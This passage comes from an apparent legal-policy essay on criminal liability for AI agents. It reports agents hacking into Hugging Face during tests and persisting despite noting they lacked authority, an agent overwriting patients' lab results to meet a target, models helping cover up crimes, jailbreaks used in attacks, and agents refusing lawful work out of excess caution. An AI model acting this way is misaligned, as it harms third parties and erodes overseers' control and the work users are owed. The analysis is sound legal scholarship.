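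Otto trusts his notebook and acts on what it contains. A lender that lets an algorithm decide every loan relies on its output in the same way, so it makes sense to say that the lender "knows" what the algorithm uses to decide. The comparison is weaker for OpenAI, because no one there was relying on what the agents had written about Hugging Face. Diamantis could answer that a company can already be liable for what a junior employee knows, even if no manager ever hears of it. But that result comes from the law's treatment of employees, not from the theory about Otto.

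Diamantis's other proposal, in "Employed Algorithms" (*Duke Law Journal*, 2023), relies directly on that treatment. He argues that the law should treat some algorithms as a company's employees. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, summarises the test as whether the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. *Respondeat superior* would then apply in the usual way, and courts would infer the required state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. This would remove the advantage a company now gains by replacing staff with software.

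Under this proposal, OpenAI would probably be guilty of hacking Hugging Face, because it could configure and stop the agents and ran them for its own research. As *Hilton* shows, prohibiting the method would not be a defence. The agents' persistence and their remarks about acting without authority would be evidence of intention.

OpenAI's best argument would be that the agents were not trying to benefit the company, because cheating on a test makes the result unreliable. A federal appeals court rejected a comparable argument in *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), where an employee was involved in falsifying records at a blood plasma centre. The company said he had acted for his own advancement, but the court answered that his advancement depended on the company doing well. An AI agent has no career to advance, but OpenAI had given the agents the goal they were pursuing,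 and American law requires only that benefiting the company be part of the aim.

Slabe calls the proposal "an elegant repair" but objects that it ignores the quality of the company's safeguards. *Respondeat superior* already does so for human employees, though American prosecutors consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company. The objection is stronger for AI because a large developer's agents perform so many tasks. Even if they broke the law in only a tiny share of them, the developer would be guilty of many crimes, however good its precautions were. Whether it faced charges would depend almost entirely on prosecutors' discretion.

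Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern of conduct, because investigating a frontier AI system is complex and expensive.

It may also be unclear whose employee an AI agent is. If a retailer uses an agent that runs on the developer's servers, both companies have some control over it and benefit from it. The retailer sets the goal and keeps the profits, while the developer trains the model, can shut it down and earns a fee. Employment law has rules for workers with two employers, but criminal courts would have to adapt them to a single model working for thousands of businesses at once.

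### Slabe's offence of preventable harm

Slabe, a former Australian policy adviser, prefers a new corporate offence modelled on the British fraud offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the accused company developed and deployed the system. Internal use, such as OpenAI's test, would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

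Unlike section 199, this offence would not require an associated person to have committed a crime. Nobody would have to attribute a state of mind to the AI agent or find one in an employee. Slabe describes it as "in substance" a negligence offence in which the defendant must disprove fault. He expects few convictions and thinks the offence's main purpose is to change how companies treat risk. The reversed burden of proof resembles the one in Canada's strict liability offences.

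However, the proposed offence could cover lawful conduct, because the harm need not result from anything that would be a crime if a human did it. For example, an agent that finds a cheaper way to make a product may ruin a competitor, which is a serious financial harm but also ordinary competition. The statute would need to define harm more narrowly, perhaps as physical injury, property damage and unauthorised access to computers. The requirement to have developed and deployed the system also seems to exclude a company that buys an agent and uses it carelessly. In the pyramid case, the offence could reach the developer but not the user.

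Slabe does not say how high the threshold should be, and the result for the Hugging Face intrusion depends on it. He says the damage was contained, so a threshold high enough to exclude minor accidents might exclude the intrusion too. If the intrusion exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have to justify running the tests without its monitors, and a conviction is quite possible on the published facts.

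The threshold fits awkwardly with the argument's opening warning about near misses. An agent that enters a hospital's network and leaves without changing anything may cause very little harm, even if its developer took no precautions. To punish that developer, the law would need an offence based on creating the danger.

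## Proposed offences for operating or releasing dangerous agents

Several recent proposals would make it a crime to run or release an AI agent without proper safeguards. The offence would be the human's decision to do so, so a court would not have to attribute the agent's conduct or state of mind to anyone. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, gave the Associated Press the example of someone who keeps a tiger in a cage with no lock. The owner is responsible for the missing lock even if they never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone.

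Criminal law already has offences for exposing the public to danger. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it a crime for employers to fail to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that their business creates. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's cooling system contained the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction although the prosecution had not proved that any bacteria escaped into the street. But the Act covers only health and safety, so it would not apply to an agent that copies files or defrauds investors.

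### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose basic offences do not cover a company that never intended its agent to enter someone else's computer. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and users, whom it calls "operators", criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

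According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, operators would be liable for "knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". The scope of this liability depends heavily on whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless.

| Possible meaning | What the prosecution must prove about the user |
|---|---|
| The user is reckless | The user knew they were running an agent and consciously took an unjustified risk of hacking damage or loss |
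| The user knows what the agent will do | The user knew that the agent would cause such damage or loss |
| The agent is reckless | The user knew they were running an agent, whatever they thought it would do |

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes something close to the second meaning. That version would add little to existing law, because users rarely know in advance that an agent will hack anyone. The third would make users liable for the agent's state of mind, which an offence based on the human decision is meant to avoid. The first best fits Hawley's description. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make users liable for reckless deployment and AI companies for reckless design.

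The test for developers seems easier to meet than "reckless design" suggests. As Mills describes it, a developer would be liable if it left out reasonable safeguards although it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. A developer that had reason to know but did not is at most negligent. The test also covers only knowledge of what the agent can do, not what it is likely to do. Any company that has tested its model's hacking skills and published the results meets the knowledge requirement, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

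Hawley and Murphy have supported requiring a higher level of fault in another bill. Both sponsored the GUARD Act, which would create crimes for companies whose chatbots for minors solicit or produce sexual content, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). As introduced, the bill would make this a crime only if the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it.

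The AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply to the pyramid scheme, because the bill concerns hacking and the agent deceived people without breaking into their computers. If the agent had also taken over strangers' email accounts to find recruits, the user could be liable for the intrusions, but only if aware of the risk that they would occur. The developer could be liable for the same intrusions if it had omitted reasonable safeguards, even if it did not know of the user.

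The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of incident the bill is meant to cover. As the developer, OpenAI knew its models could hack because it was measuring how well they did so. It would have to defend its safeguards, and its defence would be weakest on the missing monitors. As the user, OpenAI knew it was running the agents, so the prosecution would need to show that someone recognised the risk to other companies and unjustifiably took it.

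The words "damage or loss" would also help the prosecution. Copying private code may not count as damage under the CFAA, but the Act defines "loss" to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. If the bill uses that definition, the money Hugging Face spent on its investigation would count as loss. But the US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, so the new offence could not apply to the July 2026 intrusion.

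The developer test could extend to incidents like those in Anthropic's testing. An employee who honestly thought that the agents were in a simulation did not intend unauthorised access, but a prosecutor could argue that a reasonable developer checks whether a simulation is connected to the internet before running it.

Developers would also be less protected when a user jailbreaks their agent, because the user's choice to commit a crime would not be a complete defence to a charge about the developer's own safeguards. A successful jailbreak should not prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, since no developer has found a way to prevent all jailbreaks. A jury would need to compare the safeguards with those that other careful developers were using at the time.

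葉 reports that the bill would let both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers. States often bring civil cases under federal statutes, but the Justice Department normally prosecutes federal crimes, so criminal prosecutions by states would be unusual. They would also weaken the effect of federal restraint, such as the FBI director's suggestion that the bureau concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

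Published accounts of the bill give no maximum sentences. According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products cause harm. Under the CFAA, recklessly causing damage already carries up to five years in prison for a first conviction if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. A similar sentence for developers would be severe, because their offence needs only negligence.

### Prospects in Congress

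The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported the next day only that they had announced plans to introduce it. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

Hawley's Republican colleagues were cautious. At a hearing on 30 September, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, Roll Call reports. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing their own legislation on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). That may make a liability law more likely, though not necessarily a criminal one.

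Other proposals in Washington are mainly about compensation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Liability towards an injured third party is normally civil, and nothing in Transformer's account suggests a new crime. Representative Lori Trahan has released another draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

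Executive Order 14409 creates no offence either. It only sets priorities for prosecuting people whom Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes as "bad actors who employ AI agents for nefarious purposes".

### Abbott and Sarch's responsible person

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, considers a more radical solution, which is to convict AI systems themselves. They argue that this would be coherent, since the law already convicts companies. Punishing an AI system might deter the people who profit from it and publicly condemn what happened to the victims. But it would require large changes to the law, including some form of legal personality for AI, and those changes could have serious drawbacks. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work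 better.

They suggest new negligence offences for designing, testing or operating AI systems improperly. They also suggest that the law could designate a responsible person for an AI system and punish that person for failing to perform specified duties. The person would be guilty of neglecting those duties, not of whatever crime the agent appeared to commit.

For example, a bank that uses an agent to approve payments might have to register a manager who must set spending limits, review unusual transactions and be able to stop the agent. If the agent sent customers' money to a fraudster, the prosecution would examine whether the manager had met those duties. It would not have to identify which engineer had caused the agent's behaviour.

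A company might, however, give the title of responsible person to a junior employee who has little power but would take the blame. After the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the backup driver, not the company. The responsible person should therefore have the authority to refuse to deploy the agent, and the company should remain liable if it ignores that refusal.

The scheme also suits banks better than private users. In the pyramid case, the obvious candidate for designated person is the user, who may not have known that the role carried any duties. A limited duty to set a spending limit and read a weekly report would be fairer than a general duty to supervise the agent. At OpenAI, a designated person for the cyber tests would have had to decide whether to restart them on 7 July. That person might have seen all the earlier warnings together, which would be a considerable advantage even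 if nobody were ever prosecuted.

### Negligent or reckless release

A general offence of releasing a dangerous agent could cover fraud and physical injury as well as hacking. Section 36 of Britain's Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 is a useful model. Under it, a senior manager of a bank commits an offence by taking a decision that causes the bank to fail, if they knew the decision carried that risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

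A similar offence for AI agents would replace the bank's failure with a serious harm, such as a large fraud or an intrusion into another company's systems. Legislatures would have to choose between recklessness and negligence as the fault standard, and decide whether the offence requires the harm to occur.

| What the offence requires | User in the pyramid case | OpenAI when it restarted the tests |
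|---|---|---|
| Recklessness, and serious harm | Guilty only if the user knew that the agent might defraud people | Guilty only if someone knew that outsiders were at risk and the intrusion counts as serious |
| Negligence, and serious harm | Possibly guilty, after leaving the agent alone for weeks | Possibly guilty, mainly because of the missing monitors |
| Recklessness, with no harm needed | Guilty as soon as the agent starts, if the user knew of the risk | Possibly guilty even if no agent had reached Hugging Face |

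An offence that requires no harm would apply equally to two companies that released equally dangerous agents, even if only one of the agents happened to find an unprotected server and cause harm. But where no harm had occurred, prosecutors would have to prove the danger without an incident as evidence. They might have to rely on test results, which could lead developers to run fewer tests. To avoid rewarding developers for this, the offence would need to count a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

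British law already makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit a hacking offence (Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A). This could cover someone who sells an agent to criminals. But it probably does not cover a developer that expects its agent to break into computers by itself, because there may be no hacking offence if no human has the required fault. A release offence would therefore have to refer to the harmful event rather than to a crime that somebody commits.

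### Bypassing safeguards

Krook proposes an offence of bypassing an AI agent's safeguards. The hackers who used Claude against thirty targets would have been guilty of this as soon as they jailbroke it, before they attacked anyone. The offence would not cover the pyramid case, because the user never interfered with the agent. It also would not clearly apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI switched off its own safeguards for a test and did not have to bypass anyone else's.

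The main weakness of this proposal is that people also jailbreak agents for harmless reasons. A novelist may want a convincing scene about a poisoning, and a researcher may want to test the safeguards. American copyright law has a similar problem with people who break the digital locks on films and software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes this a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and it exempts some security testing. An AI offence could likewise require that the person bypassed the safeguards to commit a crime, or knew of a serious risk that the agent would cause harm without them.

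### The Law Commission

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends law reforms, has not proposed a general offence for AI agents. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) warns that autonomous systems could create liability gaps. It notes that causation and fault are difficult to prove when an AI system's behaviour is hard to explain. It also raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality in the future, but makes no recommendations.

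The Law Commission has made firm proposals for one kind of AI system, self-driving vehicles. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), its joint report with the Scottish Law Commission, recommended making companies responsible for how their vehicles behave, mostly through regulatory penalties instead of criminal charges. The report reserved criminal offences for serious wrongdoing, such as giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information from it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes such an offence, with a more serious version if someone dies or is seriously injured.

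A similar offence for AI agents would be relatively easy to define, because a court can compare what a developer told the regulator with what its tests found. But it would work only if developers had to report to a regulator. It would also not stop a developer from honestly reporting a danger and releasing the agent anyway, unless the regulator could refuse permission.

### Should the law single out AI?

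Leonard Bailey's objection that hacking laws should be technology-neutral applies to any bill written specifically for AI agents. Such a bill might quickly become outdated, and there is no obvious reason to treat an escaped agent differently from a computer worm that does the same damage.

Careful wording could meet much of the objection that these offences single out AI. An offence of releasing, without reasonable safeguards, any automated system that can break into computers would cover AI agents and other software alike. Legislatures also write special rules when a technology creates a special risk, as they have for cars, explosives and computers themselves. The present law is neutral in its wording, but in practice it favours a company that gives a task to an AI agent over one that gives it to an employee.

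### Are "reasonable safeguards" too vague?

People must be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities because it set no fixed standard of guilt. A developer could object to a "reasonable safeguards" standard on the same ground, particularly while experts disagree about which safeguards work.

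However, the Court had upheld a broad standard in the antitrust case *Nash v. United States* (1913). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law often makes a person's fate depend on "estimating rightly" a matter of degree. For more than fifty years, British employers have also had to judge what is "reasonably practicable". A court can decide more easily whether a company should have monitored a hacking test than whether a grocer's price for sugar was unjust.

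Still, the objection is a serious one when a negligence offence carries a prison sentence. Congress could require a gross departure from reasonable care, or give developers a defence if they followed a published standard. The standard could set minimum precautions for a hacking test, such as complete isolation from the internet and a monitor able to stop the agents. It would need regular updates, but developers would know before starting a test what precautions to take.

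### Security research and open models

Security researchers break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, and they sometimes need agents without the usual restrictions. If the owner has agreed to the test, the access is authorised and is not hacking. Johnson reports that Bailey helped develop policies that steered the Justice Department away from prosecuting "good faith" security research under the CFAA. Under the current policy, researchers must try to avoid harming the public.

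That policy does not bind state attorneys general, so it would not be enough under the Hawley–Murphy bill. The exception should be in the statute. It should protect a researcher who disables an agent's refusals inside a sealed network, but not one who leaves the network connected to the internet without checking.

Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so they cannot monitor how people use the models or withdraw them, and users can remove the safety limits. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can also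 be difficult to assign when one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third runs it.

A release offence could require developers to test an open model with its safety limits removed, because someone will probably remove them. If the model still could not carry out a serious attack, publishing it would be reasonable. For the most capable hacking models, though, people may be able to defeat any safeguard after publication, so a duty to use reasonable safeguards could in practice prohibit their release. A legislature that wants developers to publish those models should say so in the statute and accept that it will then have to rely on punishing the people who misuse them.

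## What each doctrine rewards in the design of AI agents

Most developers and users of AI agents will never face a criminal trial, but the threat of one can still affect how they build and use agents, and not always for the better. If a company can be guilty only when it knows about a danger, it has a reason to fix the dangers it knows about, but also a reason not to look for others.

### The expected sanction

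In 1968, the economist Gary Becker argued that people considering a crime weigh what they would gain against the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of bearing it. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine therefore counts as $100,000. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance that the fine is imposed. If courts convict half of offenders, a fine of twice the harm makes offenders pay, on average, for the damage they do.

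Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The safeguard reduces the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million, so its $4 million benefit is well worth the cost. But a developer that considers only criminal penalties will compare the $2 million with how much the safeguard reduces its expected fines, which depends on the legal rule.

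| Rule | Expected fine without the safeguard | Expected fine with it | Saving | Does the $2 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $100 million fine, 50% chance of conviction | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| Strict liability, $200 million fine, 50% chance of conviction | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Negligence, $100 million fine, 50% chance of conviction if careless | $2.5 million | Nothing | $2.5 million | Yes |
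| Knowledge required, $100 million fine, 2% chance of conviction | $0.1 million | $0.02 million | $0.08 million | No |

The negligence rule works with the smaller fine because a developer that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and is not liable. But if the need to prove carelessness lowered the chance of conviction to 40%, the developer would only break even by installing it. A careful developer also pays nothing for the 1% risk that remains, although each release still causes $1 million of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who can avoid liability by being careful tend to do too much of a dangerous activity, whereas strict liability makes them pay for all the harm they cause.

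The last row represents a developer that has not tested its product and so knows very little about it. The fine alone would make the safeguard worthwhile only if it were more than $2.5 billion. Compensation claims and lost customers also give companies reasons to be careful, but criminal law adds almost no incentive in this case.

### What each doctrine rewards

Each doctrine encourages some useful precautions, but people can also reduce their legal risk in ways that make nobody safer.

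| Doctrine | Useful choice that it rewards | Harmful choice that it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and innocent agency | Not ordering a crime | Naming a target and leaving the method open |
| Recklessness | Acting on known risks | Not testing for unknown ones |
| Wilful blindness | Asking questions once a crime seems likely | Arranging early on, for a respectable reason, to keep no records |
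| Accessory liability | Closing an account after a credible report | Not looking at what individual customers do |
| Strict liability | Anything that makes harm rarer or smaller | Making harm harder to trace |
| Strict liability with a due-diligence defence | Precautions with good records | Precautions that look better than they work |
| Corporate liability through employees | Supervising staff | Giving risky work to AI agents instead of staff |
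| Offences of unsafe release | Safeguards before release | Skipping tests, unless the offence treats this as careless |

### Vague goals and precise instructions

Users can avoid proof of intention by setting a target without saying how to reach it. This would matter less if agents behaved much better under gentle pressure than under firm orders. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, compared agents under both conditions in 40 simulated workplace tasks. In one task, a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients a day, but the records contained only 30 who were eligible. An agent decided that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably data entry errors and overwrote them so that the patients would qualify.

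Each task had one version that demanded the target and another that only described the benefits of reaching it. A 2026 revision of the study gives results for 12 models, as judged by other AI models. On average, the models intentionally broke ethical, legal or safety rules in about 33% of runs when the instructions demanded the target and 29% when they only encouraged it. Claude Opus 4.7 never did so, while Grok 4.20 did so in more than half of the runs of both versions. Softer wording therefore makes the agent only slightly safer, but it gives a prosecutor much weaker evidence of intention.

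An express prohibition can have a larger effect. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and business presentations. Half the pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and the agents could usually tell which by reading a file attached to each picture. Gemini 3 Pro chose a copyrighted picture for a website in 39.6% of runs when copyright was not mentioned, and in 10% when the user asked it to respect copyright. For people doing the same tasks, the rate fell further, from about 36% to about 2%.

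A rule that requires intention does not reward the user who adds that sentence, because a user who omits it also lacks intention. Negligence and due-diligence rules can reward it, and can also discourage developers from offering vague "maximise profit" settings like the one that made participants in the Köbis experiments more willing to cheat.

### Testing, confirmation and narrow permissions

A developer that discovers a risk and ignores it can be convicted of recklessness, but one that never looks can often say it was unaware. In the example, suppose a $100,000 test would reveal the 5% risk. After the test, the developer must either buy the $2 million safeguard or face an expected fine of $2.5 million. If it skips the test and prosecutors have only a 2% chance of proving awareness, its expected fine is $100,000. Wilful blindness does not cover a developer that skips the test, because a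 5% risk is far below the high probability that the doctrine requires.

Published incidents make ignorance harder to plead, and a legislature could remove most of the remaining advantage of ignorance by making it an offence to release a powerful agent untested.

Asking for confirmation before a risky step can expose the user to liability while protecting the developer. A user who reads that an agent is about to send customers a false statement, and approves it, has supplied good evidence of their own knowledge. Under a rule that requires knowledge, that user would have been legally safer with confirmations switched off. The developer can use confirmations to shift blame to the user, so it may prefer to ask about everything, even though people who see a hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to ask rarely and clearly,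 because it would be liable for harm that unread confirmations fail to prevent.

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. If the developer capped each agent's spending so that the worst harm was $20 million instead of $100 million, the expected harm would fall from $5 million to $1 million even if the agents misbehaved just as often. Under strict liability with a fine of twice the harm, the expected fine would fall by the same proportion. Under a rule that requires intention, the cap would make no difference to the developer's liability, because a developer that never intended the harm was not at risk of conviction.

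Refusal is most useful against users who order crimes. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports tests in which companies told agents to help cover up fraud and violent crime to protect profits. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 always refused, while Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always complied. Accessory liability gives developers only a weak reason to build in refusals, especially in the United States, because failing to do so does not prove that they wanted to help criminals. An offence of unsafe release would give them a much stronger reason.

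### When monitoring makes conviction more likely

The calculations so far assume that a safeguard does not affect the chance of conviction once harm has occurred. But monitoring raises that chance, because the logs and alerts that help a company stop a crime also help prosecutors prove it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that strict corporate liability can therefore discourage a company from monitoring itself, and that a higher fine can make the problem worse. The paper is about employees, but the same problem would arise if the law made companies strictly liable for their AI agents.

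Suppose the $2 million safeguard is a monitor that prevents four out of five harms, but its records raise the chance of conviction for the remaining harms from 50% to 80%. With a $100 million fine, the monitor cuts the developer's expected fine from $2.5 million to $0.8 million. This saving of $1.7 million is less than the monitor costs. Doubling the fine raises the saving to $3.4 million, so the developer installs the monitor. Doubling the fine would not work if the monitor prevented only one in five harms, because installing it would then increase the expected fine.

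| | Without the weaker monitor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $100 million harm | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of conviction if it happens | 50% | 80% |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $4 million |
| Expected fine, if the fine is $100 million | $2.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Expected fine, if the fine is $200 million | $5 million | $6.4 million |
| Expected fine, if monitoring reduces it from $200 million to $125 million | $5 million | $4 million |

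The developer would refuse this monitor even if it were free, although it prevents $1 million of expected harm. If the fine doubled, installing the monitor would raise the expected fine by $1.4 million instead of $0.7 million. At these conviction rates, a monitor reduces the expected fine only if it cuts the chance of harm below 3.125% (5% × 50 ÷ 80).

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may be particularly good at producing evidence. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) examined 6,743 violations of an environmental regulation by purchasing agents in an experiment. In 96% of them, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning.

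One remedy is to reduce the fine for companies that monitor themselves. The last row of the table uses Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which sets the fine at $100 million divided by 80%, or $125 million. The monitor then lowers the expected fine by $1 million, which equals the harm it prevents. The law can reward disclosure in the same way. After a harm, a monitored company that says nothing faces an 80% chance of a $125 million fine, or $100 million on average. A fine of slightly less than $100 million for companies that report the harm would make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

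*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability for employees' wrongdoing with rules that reduce liability for companies that have compliance programmes or report violations. Federal sentencing guidelines have included such reductions since 1991. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, American law has since moved towards making a company's liability depend on the care it took. Companies might buy a programme to impress prosecutors instead of one that works. For AI agents, a court could ask whether the monitor was running during the incident, who received its alerts and whether they could stop the agents.

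It is unclear how much any of this changes what companies do. In *Caring About Corporate Due Care*, Luskin (2020) describes the evidence on how strict corporate liability affects compliance as inconclusive. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties can weaken monitoring inside professional firms, contrary to the common assumption that the threat of ruin makes firms careful. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) nonetheless call corporate liability vital for deterring individuals, partly because it expresses social condemnation, but stress that governments must detect misconduct reliably.

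### Would companies have published the 2026 incidents?

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 intrusions comes from the companies responsible. Slabe cites a 24 July Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI would probably have admitted its role even if it had faced a large fine. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and informed law enforcement, so investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. But OpenAI would have been less likely to publish its detailed August report, which described the alerts its staff received and the decision to restart the tests. It might also have denied the outside investigators access to its transcripts. A lawyer preparing for a criminal trial would normally advise against volunteering any of this.

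Anthropic's disclosure would have been at greater risk. After the news about Hugging Face, the company reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed. Suppose a company in that position estimates a 5% chance that prosecutors will discover and prove such an intrusion if it stays silent, and an 80% chance of conviction if it publishes. With a $100 million fine, silence costs $5 million on average and publication costs $80 million. Publication would be cheaper only if the law cut the fine for companies that disclose to less than $6.25 million. The company would do even better not to review its old tests at all.

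A duty to report, with a separate penalty for concealment, would help only if it also required companies to review their tests. Another model is American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect a developer that reports an accidental escape, unless the developer had an earlier escape and failed to fix its cause.

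### Shell companies, open models and excessive caution

Becker's theory points towards very high fines and little enforcement, because investigations cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But a defendant can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer runs its agents through a subsidiary with assets of $10 million. Even with a $200 million fine, the safeguard reduces the subsidiary's expected payment only from $250,000 to $50,000, so the subsidiary will not spend $2 million on it.

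Making the parent company liable or requiring insurance would address this directly. Another option, which Polinsky and Shavell suggest, is to punish the dangerous act instead of the harm. Leaving out the safeguard causes $4 million of extra expected harm. If inspectors catch half of such omissions, a fine of $8 million is enough to deter them, and the subsidiary can pay it. This is a good argument for the release offences that require no harm, as long as inspectors can recognise an unsafe agent before it acts. Prison is another possibility, but Polinsky and Shavell would use it only after fines have exhausted a defendant's wealth, because it burdens society as well as the prisoner.

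Harsh rules for agents that run on a developer's servers could also push developers and users towards open-weight models. Incidents on private computers are harder to trace, and violations could become more common. When users in Hui and colleagues' experiment told agents not to worry about licences, all the proprietary models chose protected pictures less often than when users did not mention copyright, while the four open-weight models chose them more often. Llama 4 Scout's rate for websites rose from about 50% to 65%.

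If courts make mistakes, companies may also take too many precautions. Suppose the fine for negligence is $1 billion, and courts wrongly convict careful developers in 20% of cases where harm occurs. A developer that has already installed the $2 million safeguard still faces an expected fine of $2 million (1% chance of harm × 20% chance of conviction × $1 billion). It would therefore spend another $1.5 million on precautions that removed all doubt about its care, even if they prevented only $500,000 of expected harm. A developer might, for example, make its AI agent refuse lawful work or ask permission for harmless steps, or it might withhold a useful security tool.

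Slabe gives a related reason for not imposing strict criminal liability on AI developers. Society loses little if the law deters some shipments of nuclear waste, but AI has a much wider range of beneficial uses, and a rule that convicts careful laboratories along with negligent ones would deter some of those uses.

### AI agents that follow the law

The law could require a particular kind of agent instead of relying on penalties to influence developers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes work should be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when their users order them or would benefit from them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Liability for users may make a henchman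 more careful, but the agent will still break the law when the expected benefit is large enough.

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. The duties would cover central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and agents could sometimes take actions whose legality was uncertain. They think programmers don't need to translate a few laws into code, as older proposals imagined, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

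O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an AI agent in government to show beforehand that it follows the law. Their case is strongest there because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does little. Human officials also sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government would lose that protection if it replaced them with AI agents that obey such orders. For less dangerous uses, they are unsure when a requirement would be justified.

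One objection is that someone must decide what the law means when lawyers disagree. If developers decide, a few companies will have great power over what everyone's agents may do, and they may choose the most cautious reading to protect themselves. An agent that works across borders may also face contradictory laws. And a government that passes unjust laws would have agents that reliably obey them. The proposal's limits on scope reduce these problems but do not solve them.

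A practical objection is that developers can't yet make agents follow the law reliably. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55% of runs and the worst in 38%. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made little difference. These are old models and the test examined only the first step of each task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the result suggests that giving an agent the text of the law is not enough to make it comply.

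Anyone certifying a law-following agent would also need to check more than its final output. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that checking only the output misses omissions. For example, an agent may produce the right report but never ask whether customers have consented to the use of their data. The paper therefore proposes a test that examines each step an agent takes while its task conflicts with the rules.

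### Deterring the agent itself

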